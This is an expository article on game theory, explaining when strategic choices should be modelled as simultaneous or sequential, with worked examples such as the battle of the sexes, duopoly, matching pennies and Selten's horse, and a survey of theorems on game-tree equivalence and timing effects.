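# Modelling choices as simultaneous or sequential when agents cannot see what others do

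## Game trees, information sets and simultaneous moves

Game theory studies situations in which the result for each decision-maker depends on what the others do. A model of such a situation must specify whether the participants choose simultaneously or sequentially. The two kinds of model often predict different behaviour from the same people with the same options and interests. The difference between them lies in what each participant knows when choosing, not in when they choose. If two firms submit sealed bids a week apart and neither bid can leak before the deadline, the later bidder knows no more than if both had bid in the same minute.

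Osborne (2005), in *Strategic and extensive games*, defines the simplest kind of game by its players, the actions open to each of them, and each player's preferences over the possible combinations of actions. Theorists usually record these preferences as payoffs, numbers that are higher for outcomes the player likes better. The definition does not mention time, but the methods for solving such a game assume that each player commits to an action before learning what anyone else has chosen. A simultaneous-move game is therefore one in which every player chooses without knowing the others' choices, even if they choose at different times. In practice, according to teaching slides from Comlabgames, moves are effectively simultaneous if they are all made before anyone can react.

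The battle of the sexes is a standard small example. Ann and Ben want to spend the evening together, but Ann prefers the concert and Ben prefers the football. If they end up in different places, neither enjoys the evening. Each cell below gives Ann's payoff and then Ben's.

| | Ben: concert | Ben: football |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: concert** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: football** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

The usual way to predict play is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. In this table, a strategy is a choice of venue. Both going to the concert is an equilibrium because Ann gets her best payoff and Ben's payoff would fall from 2 to 0 if he went to the football alone. Both going to the football is an equilibrium for the same reason, with the roles reversed. Going to different events is not an equilibrium, since either of them could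 gain by joining the other.

In another equilibrium, the players use mixed strategies, choosing at random with fixed probabilities. Ann goes to the concert two times in three, and Ben goes to the football two times in three. Given Ann's probabilities, Ben expects 2 × 2/3 = 4/3 from the concert and 4 × 1/3 = 4/3 from the football, so he has no reason to change his own probabilities, and the same is true for Ann. They meet on only four evenings in nine, and each expects 4/3, which is less than the 2 that either would get by always meeting at the other's favourite venue.

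### Trees, information sets and strategies

The extensive form describes a game as a tree that shows who moves at each point, what they can do, what they know, and the payoffs at the end. The idea goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944 and to Harold Kuhn's work of the early 1950s. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, introduces it with an entry game in which a challenger decides whether to enter an incumbent's market. If the challenger stays out, the game ends with 1 for the challenger and 2 for the incumbent. If the challenger enters, the incumbent either acquiesces, which gives the challenger 2 and the incumbent 1, or fights, which gives both 0. The tree starts with the challenger's decision, continues to the incumbent's decision if the challenger enters, and has three endpoints.

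In the entry game, the incumbent sees what the challenger did. When a player cannot see an earlier move, theorists use an information set, a group of points in the tree that the player about to move cannot tell apart. The player must therefore make the same choice at every point in the set. A dotted line usually joins the points. The same actions must be available at each one, because otherwise the player could work out where she was from her options. When every information set contains a single point and players move one at a time, each player sees all earlier moves, so the game has perfect information and is fully sequential.

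A strategy is a complete plan giving a choice at every information set where the player might have to move. The word "complete" makes strategies much more numerous than actions. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, give the case of two people who divide two indivisible units of a good. One proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it. There are three possible splits, so the proposer has three strategies. The responder has eight, because she needs an answer ready for each proposal and there are 2 × 2 × 2 ways to combine the answers. *Deriving Normal Form from Extensive Form Games* (2018), a teaching note, contains the general rule: multiply together the numbers of actions at all of a player's information sets. (These are pure strategies, the ones without randomising.)

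When players move in an order they can see, Nash equilibrium allows some odd predictions. The entry game has two Nash equilibria. In one, the challenger enters and the incumbent acquiesces. In the other, the challenger stays out because the incumbent plans to fight. That plan doesn't lower the incumbent's payoff as long as nobody enters, so it can be part of a Nash equilibrium. But if the challenger did enter, the incumbent would get 1 from acquiescing and 0 from fighting, so it would not fight.

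In 1965 Reinhard Selten proposed a remedy, subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium that remains one in every subgame. A subgame is a self-contained part of the game, and it can't begin in the middle of an information set, because the player there would not know which game she was in. In the entry game, the incumbent's decision after "in" is a subgame. Fighting is not optimal there, so entry followed by acquiescence is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. Backward induction, which solves a game from the last move to the first, gives the same answer. The incumbent's best reply to entry is to acquiesce, so the challenger compares 2 from entering with 1 from staying out, and enters. This assumes that the incumbent is free to decide after seeing the entry. Osborne notes that if it could commit beforehand to fighting, the challenger would stay out and the incumbent would be better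 off.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Subgame-Perfect Nash Equilibrium* explains that backward induction requires players who can see earlier moves and a game that must end. Subgame perfection applies more widely, but in a game with only one subgame it rules out no Nash equilibria.

### The battle of the sexes as three trees

In the simultaneous version, the tree has a single decision point, where Ann and Ben both act. Four branches leave it, one for each pair of choices, and each ends in the payoffs from the table. Ann and Ben have one information set each. Both sets contain this point, but they count as two because they belong to different players. *Compactification of Extensive Game Structures and Backward Dominance Procedure* (Liu, 2019) states this convention explicitly.

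In a **hidden sequence**, players move in a known order but later players do not see earlier moves. Ann's decision point is at the top of the tree, with two branches, concert and football. Each branch leads to a point where Ben chooses between concert and football, which makes four endpoints. A dotted line joins Ben's two points because he knows that Ann has already decided but not what she chose.

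The fully sequential game has the same tree without the dotted line. Ben has one decision point after Ann chooses the concert and another after she chooses the football, and he knows which one he is at.

In both the simultaneous game and the hidden sequence, each player has exactly one information set with two actions. Ben's information set contains one point in the simultaneous tree and two in the hidden sequence, but he knows equally little about Ann's choice in both. He has a separate decision for each of Ann's possible actions only in the fully sequential tree.

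In the simultaneous game Ann and Ben each have two strategies, which gives the same table as before, with two pure equilibria and one mixed. In the hidden sequence Ben still has only two strategies, because he must do the same thing at both of his decision points, so the table and its three equilibria are unchanged. Subgame perfection can't rule out any of them, because Ben's decision points share an information set and the only subgame is the whole game. The standard theory therefore treats a hidden sequence as equivalent to simultaneous play.

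In the fully sequential game, Ben has four strategies. He can go to the concert whatever Ann does, go to the football whatever she does, follow her, or do the opposite of what she does. The table grows to eight cells.

| | Always concert | Follow Ann | Opposite of Ann | Always football |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: concert** | 4, 2 | 4, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: football** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

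Three pairs of pure strategies are Nash equilibria: Ann at the concert with Ben always going to the concert, Ann at the concert with Ben following her wherever she goes, and Ann at the football with Ben always going to the football. The last relies on an empty threat, as in the entry game. It is as if Ben had announced that he would go to the football whatever Ann did, and Ann gave in. But if she went to the concert and he saw it, he would get 2 by joining her and 0 by keeping his word. Backward induction rules out this equilibrium. Ben's best choice is always to follow Ann, so she compares 4 from the concert with 2 from the football and goes to the concert. The unique subgame-perfect equilibrium is therefore the second pair, in which Ann picks the concert and Ben follows her. Osborne uses a game with the same structure, and payoffs half as large, to show that only one of three Nash equilibria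 may be subgame perfect.

Ann's guaranteed 4 is a first-mover advantage, the extra payoff a player gets from committing first when the others can see the choice. She also commits first in the hidden sequence, but there the standard theory predicts no advantage from doing so.

### Two ways to write simultaneous moves

A modeller can draw simultaneous play in a tree in two ways. The first lets several players act at a single point, as in the simultaneous tree above. Liu uses this notation, giving each point a set of active players and one branch for every combination of their actions. The second keeps the older rule that only one player moves at any point. The modeller invents an order for the players and puts all of each player's points into one information set, so that nobody learns anything from the order. The resulting tree is the same as one in which the players move in sequence without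 seeing each other's moves.

Liu describes a mechanical way to pass between the two trees, an operation called interchange/simultanizing, which Battigalli and colleagues adapted from a transformation that goes back to Thompson. It moves points in the same information set up to an earlier point from which they all descend. In the hidden sequence, it moves Ben's two points up to Ann's, which produces the tree in which Ann and Ben act simultaneously.

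The invented order can, however, break a game's symmetry. Sudhölter, Rosenmüller and Peleg (2000), in *The canonical extensive form of a game form Part II. Representation*, take the battle of the sexes as their motivating case. Swapping both the players and the venues gives the same game back. A tree with Ann at the top and Ben below her loses this symmetry because the swap changes the order of moves, and the modeller could just as well have put Ben on top. Sudhölter et al. also suspect that the order could affect play. When Ann is on top, it is common knowledge that she moves first (everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on), and they think the concert becomes the likelier meeting place. They cite experiments by Rapoport in support. Standard theory does not predict this effect, because the equilibria are the same for either order.

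Their own answer is a tree that keeps every symmetry of the original game. They prove that for any finite game there is exactly one way of building such a tree that is as small as possible and stays consistent when some strategies are deleted. The result is elegant, but most modellers draw the moves in an arbitrary order and ask the reader to ignore it.

### Counting what each model assumes

If each player has two actions, the simultaneous and sequential models of a two-player game differ by one information set. The difference grows very quickly as players are added.

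In simultaneous play, each of the *n* players has one information set and two pure strategies in either notation. If the players are given an invented order, the tenth player's information set contains 512 points, but that player still makes only one decision.

In the fully sequential game, the first player has one information set. The second has two, one for each action the first might have taken. The third has four, and player *k* has 2^(*k*−1), so the total is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(*n*−1) = 2^*n* − 1. By the multiplication rule, player *k* has 2 raised to the power 2^(*k*−1) strategies.

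| Players | Information sets, simultaneous | Information sets, fully sequential | Last player's strategies, fully sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 31 | 65,536 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 | 2^512 |

The tenth player has 2^512 possible plans, a number with 155 digits, but when her turn comes she is at one of her 512 information sets and only has to compare two actions. The model does require her to have observed all nine earlier choices and to know who made each. Across the ten players, that adds up to 45 observations, compared with none in simultaneous play.

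Players who move early have to do most of the reasoning. To use backward induction in a game with ten players and two actions, the first player must work out what every later player would do in every circumstance, which is 1,022 decisions, before making his own. He must also be confident that the later players will see what they should see and reason as he expects. If payoffs depend only on how many people choose each action, and not on who they are, player *k* faces only *k* situations that differ in ways that matter. Ten players then need 55 comparisons instead of 1,023, though they must still make them in the right order and without mistakes.

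It is doubtful that people reason this way through long trees. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*, call backward induction a natural way for players to analyse a game if the horizon is fairly short. Their textbook shows it failing in the centipede game, where two players take turns to stop or continue, and each "continue" costs the mover $1 and gives the other $2. With three turns each, both end up with $3 if nobody ever stops. Backward induction predicts that the first player will stop at once, leaving both with nothing, but in experiments people tend not to stop immediately. Osborne and Rubinstein attribute this partly to embarrassment at taking a dollar at the other's expense, and partly to uncertainty about how the other player reasons. This uncertainty matters for long sequential models because an early mover's calculation is only as good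 as his guess about everyone who moves after him.

Players might instead learn the right behaviour from experience, without calculation. Osborne describes this reading of subgame perfection, in which people play many times and occasionally make mistakes, so everyone eventually sees what happens off the usual path. He adds that the reading is strained when some situations arise only after a long series of mistakes. This problem already appears with ten players. Of the tenth player's 512 information sets, one is reached when no earlier player makes a mistake, nine when exactly one does, and 36 when exactly two do. The other 466 require three or more mistakes. If each player errs independently one time in a hundred, any given one of those 466 is reached at most about once in a million plays.

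Players who move simultaneously don't need to observe each other or follow a long chain of inference, but each of the ten must correctly expect what the other nine will do without seeing it. Nash equilibrium assumes these expectations are correct, and Osborne again justifies this by long experience, with opponents newly drawn each time from a large population. Ann and Ben have no such experience on their first evening, and the table alone gives them no way to choose among its three equilibria.

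## The standard view: what counts is what each player can see

Textbooks usually base the choice between simultaneous and sequential models on what each player can see when choosing. If later players can see earlier moves, the model should be sequential. If they can't, it should be simultaneous, even when everyone knows who went first. On this view, seeing earlier moves changes the prediction, but the order of moves in time makes no difference if players can't see them. A few small games are enough to support the first claim. The second is less obvious, and its defence rests on theorems about game trees that go back to the early 1950s.

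### What changes when players can see earlier moves

Two firms sell the same product, and each chooses how much of it to make. The price is 120 − *q*₁ − *q*₂, where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the quantities made by firms 1 and 2, and production costs nothing. Firm 1's profit is therefore *q*₁ × (120 − *q*₁ − *q*₂).

Suppose neither firm can see the other's quantity. If firm 1 expects firm 2 to make *q*₂, firm 1's most profitable quantity is *q*₁ = 60 − *q*₂/2. Likewise, firm 2's best quantity is 60 − *q*₁/2. Both conditions hold only when each firm makes 40, which gives a price of 40 and a profit of 1,600 each. Economists call this the Cournot outcome, after Augustin Cournot, who analysed this kind of competition in 1838.

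If firm 1 instead chooses first and firm 2 sees *q*₁ before choosing its own quantity, firm 2's best quantity is still 60 − *q*₁/2, but it no longer has to guess *q*₁. Firm 1 can predict this reply, so it expects a price of 120 − *q*₁ − (60 − *q*₁/2) = 60 − *q*₁/2 and a profit of *q*₁ × (60 − *q*₁/2), which is highest at *q*₁ = 60. Firm 2 then makes 30, the price falls to 30, and the profits are 1,800 for firm 1 and 900 for firm 2. The economist Rudolf Kerschbamer credits Heinrich von Stackelberg with showing in 1934 that a firm can gain by committing to a larger output than would be best in simultaneous play.

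The extra profit comes from firm 2's reaction. When each firm produces 40 units, firm 1 gains nothing from producing one more if firm 2 can't see it, because the extra unit sells for about 40 but lowers the price of the 40 units firm 1 already sells by about 1 each. If firm 2 sees the extra unit, it cuts its own output by half a unit, so the price falls by only half as much and firm 1 gains about 20. Firm 2 knows more when it chooses than it does in the simultaneous game, but it ends up 700 worse off because firm 1 knows that firm 2 will see its output.

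In matching pennies, visibility hurts the player who moves first. Ann and Ben each put down a coin. Ben pays Ann a dollar if the coins show the same side, and Ann pays Ben a dollar if they don't. When neither can see the other's coin, the only equilibrium is for both to choose heads half the time, and on average neither wins anything. If Ann has to put her coin down first in plain view, Ben picks the other side and wins a dollar every time. In any game where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player whose opponent sees their move before choosing can't do better than in simultaneous play, and often does worse.

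In a game of pure coordination, the players have no conflict of interest. Suppose Ann and Ben want to meet. They get 2 each if both go to the café, 1 each if both go to the station, and nothing if they miss each other. In simultaneous play, both going to the station is an equilibrium because neither gains by going to the café alone. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each goes to the café with probability 1/3, with an expected payoff of only 2/3 each. If Ben can see where Ann goes, he will follow her, so she goes to the café to get 2 instead of 1. Meeting at the station is still a Nash equilibrium, but only if Ben threatens to go to the station even when Ann goes to the café. Subgame perfection rules this out because the threat is empty.

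In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, it makes no difference whether one player can see the other's choice. If both cooperate, they get 2 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player therefore gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect when neither can see the other's choice. If Ben sees Ann's choice before making his own, he still defects whatever she chose, and since she knows this, she defects too.

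| Game | Neither player sees the other's move | The second player sees the first move |
|---|---|---|
| Duopoly | Quantities 40 and 40, profits 1,600 and 1,600 | Quantities 60 and 30, profits 1,800 and 900 |
| Matching pennies | Both randomise, average payoff 0 | The second player always wins the dollar |
| Coordination | 2 each, 1 each or an average of 2/3 each | 2 each |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both defect, 1 each | Both defect, 1 each |

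The result for the prisoner's dilemma depends more on Ben's payoffs than on Ann's. Suppose Ben likes to repay cooperation, so he gets 3 when both cooperate and only 2 when he defects against a cooperator, while Ann's payoffs stay the same. In simultaneous play, defecting is still better for Ann whatever Ben does, so she defects. Ben expects this and defects too, and both get 1. But if Ben can see Ann's choice, he will copy it. Ann then gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so she cooperates, even though defecting would give her a higher payoff against any fixed choice of his. An earlier move that others can see affects the outcome only if some later player's best choice depends on it.

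### The error in treating unseen moves as seen

A fully sequential tree is the wrong model when later players can't see the earlier moves. It lets later players condition their plans on facts they don't have, and it lets earlier players count on responses that the later players can't make.

The duopoly illustrates both parts. In the fully sequential game, firm 2's strategy is a rule, "make 60 − *q*₁/2". If firm 2 doesn't know *q*₁, it can't follow the rule and has to pick a single quantity. Suppose an adviser to firm 1 uses the sequential model anyway and recommends making 60. Firm 2 hasn't seen this choice and makes 40. The price falls to 20, and firm 1 earns 1,200 instead of the 1,600 it would have earned by also making 40.

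Even if firm 2 believes in the same model and makes 30, firm 1's best quantity is 45, which earns 45 × 45 = 2,025, compared with 1,800 from making 60. If firm 2 expects 45, it makes 37.5, and firm 1's best answer to that is 41.25. The quantities converge to 40 each as this continues. So 60 and 30 is not an equilibrium when firm 1's quantity is hidden. In the visible game, firm 1 sticks to 60 only because firm 2 would notice any change and react to it.

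A modeller who wrongly assumes that the second player sees the first player's move would predict that Ann loses every round of matching pennies. In the coordination game, he would predict that the players meet at the café, although meeting at the station or missing each other is equally consistent with rational play. He would be right about the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, but only because Ben's best choice there is the same whatever Ann does.

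The error grows with the number of players. If ten people can't observe each other, a fully sequential model, in which each player sees every earlier move, includes 45 observations that never happen, and the first player's calculation depends on them.

The reverse error is to use a simultaneous model when the moves are visible. This leaves out reactions that really happen, so the modeller would predict 40 and 40 in a market where the first firm can safely make 60. (Players who see earlier moves only imperfectly raise further questions, since even slight noise can matter.)

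### Why clock order alone should not matter

The standard view also covers moves made in sequence when later players cannot see the earlier moves. Von Neumann and Morgenstern (2007), in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the anniversary edition of their 1944 book, distinguish the order of moves from what players know about them. They call an earlier move "preliminary" to a later one only if the player making the later move knows the result of the earlier one, so a move can come first without being preliminary. *Are there timing effects in coordination game experiments?* (Li, 2007) describes their position as being that timing never matters without observability, because the moves are then equivalent to simultaneous ones.

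The argument for this starts from the definition of a strategy as a complete plan. A player can write down what to do in every situation she might face and give the sheet to an umpire to carry out. Her instructions can refer to another player's move only where she would have seen that move. Ben will never learn what Ann did, so in the battle of the sexes he can write only "concert" or "football". The result is the same whichever sheet the umpire opens first. It also doesn't matter whether Ben wrote his sheet before Ann, after her or at the same time, because his possible instructions and their consequences are the same in each case.

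This shows that the order leaves Ben's options and payoffs unchanged. It does not quite show that he will choose the same thing, because his choice also depends on what he expects Ann to do, and that expectation might change once he knows that she went first. Defenders of the standard view reply that the order doesn't change her options or payoffs either, so he has no reason to expect anything different from her. Weber, Camerer and Knez, in *Timing and Virtual Observability in Ultimatum Bargaining and "Weak Link" Coordination Games*, describe it as a principle of game theory that the timing of unobserved moves is irrelevant, and report that people in experiments violate this principle.

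### Swapping two unseen moves

F. B. Thompson turned the informal argument into a theorem in 1952. His research memorandum for the RAND Corporation, *Equivalence of Games in Extensive Form*, describes four simple operations on game trees that together can turn any game into any equivalent game. One of them swaps two moves when neither player can see the other's. In matching pennies, for example, if Ann puts her coin under a cup and then Ben puts down his, the swap produces an equivalent game in which Ben moves first.

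1. The original tree has the same shape as the hidden battle of the sexes, with Ann on top and Ben's two decision points below her in one information set. From left to right, the four endpoints are heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails, with Ann's coin named first.
2. The modeller checks that the swap is legitimate. Ben gets to move whatever Ann does, and all the points he might be at belong to one information set, so he can't make his choice depend on hers.
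3. Ben's decision goes to the top of the tree. He had the same options and the same knowledge at both of his old points, so a single point can replace them.
4. Ann gets a decision point at the end of each of Ben's two branches. A dotted line joins these points because she did not know his choice in the original tree and must not learn it now.
5. The modeller reattaches the endpoints so that each pair of coins leads to the same payoffs as before. Heads-tails moves from second place to third, and tails-heads moves from third place to second.

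In the new tree Ben moves first and Ann second. Each of them still has one information set and two strategies, and each pair of strategies produces the same result as before, so the payoff table is unchanged. The swap would fail if Ben could see Ann's coin. He would then have two information sets and a separate decision at each, and the modeller couldn't place both decisions before Ann's move.

Another of Thompson's operations merges consecutive moves by the same player. Suppose Ann first decides whether to go out and then, having learned nothing new, chooses between the concert and the football. She might as well choose once between home, the concert and the football. A further operation adds a superfluous move, a decision that has no effect on the result. The last, inflation/deflation, splits or merges a player's information sets where her own earlier choices already determine which part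 of the tree she is in.

### How much equivalence is too much

Thompson counted two games as equivalent if they have the same reduced normal form, the payoff table left after merging strategies that give everyone the same payoffs whatever the others do. He proved that two finite games are equivalent in this sense exactly when a finite series of the four operations turns one into the other.

This notion of equivalence is broader than the standard view needs, as the entry game from the previous section shows. A modeller can add a superfluous decision for the incumbent after "stay out", with the same payoffs of 1 and 2 whether he chooses "fight" or "acquiesce". Since his choice only matters if the challenger has entered, the modeller can then join this decision to his real one with a dotted line, so that he no longer sees what the challenger did. Swapping the moves or making them simultaneous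 changes nothing further. A game with a visible first move has become a simultaneous game with the same two-by-two table. But this version has no subgame after entry, so subgame perfection can no longer rule out the empty threat to fight.

Some theorists accept this result. *Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures* (Battigalli, Leonetti and Maccheroni, 2019) reports that Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens extended Thompson's theorem to games with chance moves in 1986 and argued that the operations leave all the strategic features of a game unchanged. On that view, a good prediction should depend only on the payoff table. Seeing an earlier move would then matter only because it gives the later player more strategies in the table. This accounts for the duopoly and matching pennies, but it rules out the usual explanation of why entry deters the incumbent from fighting.

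In 1994 Susan Elmes and Philip Reny objected to a different part of Thompson's list, inflation/deflation, because it can turn a game in which players remember everything they knew and did into one in which they forget some of it. They dropped that operation and modified the addition of a superfluous move. With the revised list they could still turn any game into any other with the same reduced normal form, without making any player forget anything. Battigalli and colleagues find this more appealing because they regard memory as a personal trait, like a preference, and think the rules of a game should describe only the information that reaches the players.

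Battigalli and colleagues use a stricter notion of equivalence, which ignores payoffs and compares which endpoint of the tree each combination of plans leads to. Two of a player's strategies count as one plan if they differ only at points that her own earlier choices prevent her from reaching. Two game structures are behaviourally equivalent if, after relabelling, they have the same plans and each combination of plans leads to the same endpoint. The main theorem is that two structures are behaviourally equivalent exactly when one can be turned into the other using only two operations and their reverses. One operation merges consecutive moves by the same player, and the other makes unseen sequential moves simultaneous. The classic swap therefore takes two steps, from one order to simultaneous play and from there to the other order.

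Under this definition, the visible entry game and its simultaneous version are different games, because the first has three endpoints and the second has four. Adding a superfluous move, which turned one into the other, is no longer an allowed transformation.

The proof also gives a test for which players really move without information. Every game structure has exactly one smallest tree, apart from relabelling, and the plans and endpoints are enough to reconstruct it. A player moves at the top of this tree if her plans fall into at least two groups that lead to separate sets of endpoints.

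In the hidden battle of the sexes, Ann's two plans lead to separate sets of endpoints, and so do Ben's. Both players therefore act at the top of the tree, and the smallest version of the hidden sequence is the simultaneous tree. In the fully sequential game, Ann's plans still lead to separate sets of endpoints, but Ben's do not. His plan to follow Ann shares one endpoint with his plan always to go to the concert and another with his plan always to go to the football. His plan to do the opposite of Ann also shares an endpoint with each of those two plans. Ben's four plans therefore form a single group, and his decisions have to stay below Ann's. A single definition of equivalence thus groups hidden sequences with simultaneous play and separates both from games with visible moves, as the standard view does.

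### From the same tree to the same behaviour

These theorems are about game trees, but a modeller who wants to predict behaviour also needs a solution concept, such as Nash equilibrium. The claim about clock order holds for a solution concept only if swapping unseen moves leaves its solutions unchanged. Battigalli and colleagues report that Nash equilibrium, the repeated elimination of dominated strategies, and Kohlberg and Mertens's strategic stability each give the same solutions for any two games with the same reduced normal form. Subgame perfection can give different solutions for such games, as the entry game showed, but its solutions do not change when unseen moves are swapped. The order of unseen moves is therefore irrelevant for the concepts that most applied work uses.

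One exception is weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which many economics textbooks teach. Its predictions can change even after a simple swap. Players must hold beliefs about where they are in the tree, but those beliefs are almost unrestricted at points that the equilibrium never reaches. Battigalli and colleagues cite an example by Roger Myerson. They also decline to treat any form of invariance as a test of rationality. In their view, a theorist should justify a solution concept on other grounds and then find out which operations leave its predictions unchanged.

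Liu disagrees more directly with Kohlberg and Mertens. She argues that the order of decisions matters for players who reason by a generalised form of backward induction. At each turn, these players assume that everyone will choose sensibly from then on, but they don't assume that others' earlier choices were sensible. Moving a decision from after a player's turn to before it can therefore change what that player believes about the decision.

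The version of the prisoner's dilemma in which Ben likes to repay cooperation shows what this could mean. If he and Ann move simultaneously, he has to assume that she is choosing sensibly, which for her means defecting, so he defects. If she moved earlier and he can't see what she did, he can believe that she cooperated by mistake. Cooperating would then be reasonable for him, although the two trees are behaviourally equivalent.

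Liu is right that such reasoning isn't neutral about order, but it is odd to apply it to a hidden sequence. Players have good reason to stop assuming that earlier choices were sensible when they have just seen one that wasn't. Ben has seen nothing, so the passage of time gives him no new reason to doubt that Ann chose sensibly. Liu notes that concepts that treat past and future alike are more robust to changes in the order of decisions.

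### Decisions without an objective order

Physics provides another argument against giving weight to the order of unseen moves. In special relativity, all observers agree on the order of two events only if a signal travelling no faster than light could get from one to the other. Otherwise, observers can disagree about the order without any of them being wrong. Physicists call such pairs of events spacelike-separated.

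Fourny (2020), in *Games in Minkowski Spacetime*, applies this to decisions. Alice is on Earth and Bob is on Mars, at least four light-minutes away. If they decide within four minutes of each other, neither can know what the other has chosen. Suppose the distance is exactly four light-minutes and Bob decides two minutes after Alice on a clock shared by the two planets. For an observer flying from Earth towards Mars at half the speed of light, the two decisions would be simultaneous. For a faster observer, Bob would have decided first. It would therefore make little sense to ask whether the game is really simultaneous or a hidden sequence with Alice moving first. The same can happen on Earth, and Fourny mentions high-frequency trading. Light takes nearly four milliseconds to travel between New York and Chicago, so if a trader in each city acts within that time of the other, their trades have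 no objective order.

Simultaneous and fully sequential games are the two extremes in this framework. All the decisions are spacelike-separated in a simultaneous game and timelike-separated in a fully sequential one. Other games fall in between, with some players knowing about certain earlier choices but not others. Fourny shows how to turn any such game into an ordinary tree, where the dotted lines represent the limits that the speed of light puts on what players can know. The modeller has to put the decisions in some order to draw the tree, but if two decisions are spacelike-separated, either order will do.

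This is a strong argument for the cases it covers, because those decisions have no order for a theory to take into account. But most hidden sequences do have a definite order. If two sealed bids are made a week apart, every observer agrees on which came first, and the second bidder doesn't know the first bid only because the envelope is closed. Fourny leaves such cases out by assuming that players know everything that light could have brought them, and he acknowledges that real players might not. For sealed bids, the standard view has to rely on the umpire argument and the theorems about trees.

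### The fear of being spied on

Battigalli and colleagues proved that hidden sequences and simultaneous play are behaviourally equivalent, but they also give a reason why players might treat them differently. Only someone who moves first can be "afraid (or hopeful) of being spied on". If Ann's coin is already under the cup, Ben might find a way to look at it before placing his own, which he can't do if they both put their coins down at the same moment. Battigalli and colleagues therefore use separate trees for real simultaneity and hidden sequence.

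Whether Ann wants Ben to peek depends on the game. In matching pennies, a one-in-ten chance that he peeks costs her ten cents a round on average, and she can do no better than keep randomising. In the battle of the sexes, she wants him to peek, because he would then follow her to the concert.

In the duopoly, firm 1 produces more when firm 2 is more likely to see its quantity. Suppose both firms know that firm 2 will see firm 1's quantity with probability *p* and will otherwise rely on a correct expectation of it. Firm 1's equilibrium quantity is then 120/(3 − *p*), which is 40 when *p* = 0, about 41.4 when *p* = 0.1, 48 when *p* = 0.5 and 60 when *p* = 1.

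A defender of the standard view can accept all of this. A possible leak affects what players may come to know, so it belongs in the tree as a chance event after which Ben either sees Ann's move or doesn't. A tree without that event describes a situation in which nobody can look, so the players have no reason to fear a leak. This defence works, but it means that clock order is irrelevant only if the moves are hidden and the players are sure of it. If they are unsure, the order matters because it determines whose choice could leak to whom.

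*Rationalizability, Observability and Common Knowledge* (Penta and Zuazo-Garin, 2022) studies general two-player games in which players may be unsure whether the game is simultaneous or whether the second player will see the first player's move. They may also be unsure what the other believes about this, what the other believes about their own beliefs, and so on. An earlier draft, *Rationalizability and Observability* (Penta and Zuazo-Garin, 2018), looks for predictions that hold whatever the players believe at the far end of this chain of beliefs, assuming only that players are rational and that this is common knowledge. In unanimity games, where players have to agree on an option to get anything from it, these predictions rule out every action that belongs to an inefficient equilibrium. In games where one player's gain is the other's loss, they support choosing the action with the best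 worst case.

The café and station example shows why doubt can have such a large effect. If Ann thinks Ben will see where she goes, she goes to the café because he will follow. If Ben can't see her but believes she thinks he can, he expects her at the café and goes there too. If Ann knows he can't see her but believes he holds this belief about her, she also goes to the café. The same reasoning works however many layers of belief separate the players from the original doubt. Meeting at the station remains possible only if there is no doubt at any layer, so that it is common knowledge between Ann and Ben that he can't see her.

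## The view that order counts even when earlier moves are hidden

In 1990 the economist David Kreps described what he saw when Stanford University students played the battle of the sexes with one player choosing first and the other choosing without seeing that choice. By his informal count, the first player got his or her favourite equilibrium more than 70 per cent of the time. If Ann goes first, that equilibrium is both players going to the concert. Kreps accepted that the order changes neither the strategies nor the payoffs. But he complained, in a passage Penta and Zuazo-Garin quote, that formal theory explained little or nothing about where the students' expectations came from or when such expectations would arise.

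The students' choices were consistent with Nash equilibrium, since meeting at the concert is an equilibrium of the hidden game. But the payoff table has three equilibria, and the students seem to have used the order of moves to choose among them. There are several proposed explanations for how they could do this.

### Pretending that hidden moves are visible

In 1985 the economists Amershi, Sadanand and Sadanand began circulating a concept they called manipulated Nash equilibrium. They proposed that players consider each other's points of view, and that each imagines what would happen if later players could see the move he or she is about to make. In this way, the first mover can steer the others towards an equilibrium.

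Weber and colleagues later gave this idea the name virtual observability. One of them, Colin Camerer, had suggested that knowing that someone has already moved feels much like having seen the move. Their version is a procedure for choosing among the equilibria of a game with hidden moves:

1. Keep the order of moves, but pretend that each player sees all earlier ones.
2. Find the subgame-perfect equilibria of this imagined game by backward induction.
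3. Check whether any of them leads to choices that are also a Nash equilibrium of the real game, in which the moves are hidden.
4. If one does, predict those choices. If none does, predict that timing makes no difference.

In the battle of the sexes, Ann would go to the concert if Ben could see her, and he would follow. Meeting there is also an equilibrium when he can't see her, so it passes the check. In the duopoly, firm 1 would produce 60 and firm 2 would produce 30 if firm 2 could see firm 1's quantity. That is not an equilibrium when firm 1's quantity is hidden, so it fails the check and the prediction stays at 40 each. In matching pennies, the outcome with a visible first coin also fails, because the only equilibrium with hidden coins is for both players to randomise.

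Changing the order alone can change the prediction, even in a game with more than two players. *Selten's Horse* (Sadanand and Tsakas, 2023) uses a three-player game that Selten invented in 1975. Player 1 chooses down or across. If she goes across, player 2 then chooses down or across. If either of them goes down, player 3 chooses left or right without knowing which of them did so. If both go across, the game ends. The payoffs below are for players 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

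| | Player 3: left | Player 3: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 goes down** | 3, 3, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 across, player 2 down** | 4, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| **Both across** | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The game has two equilibria in pure strategies. In one, player 1 goes down and player 3 chooses left, giving players 1, 2 and 3 payoffs of 3, 3 and 2. In the other, players 1 and 2 both go across because player 3 plans to choose right, and everyone gets 1.

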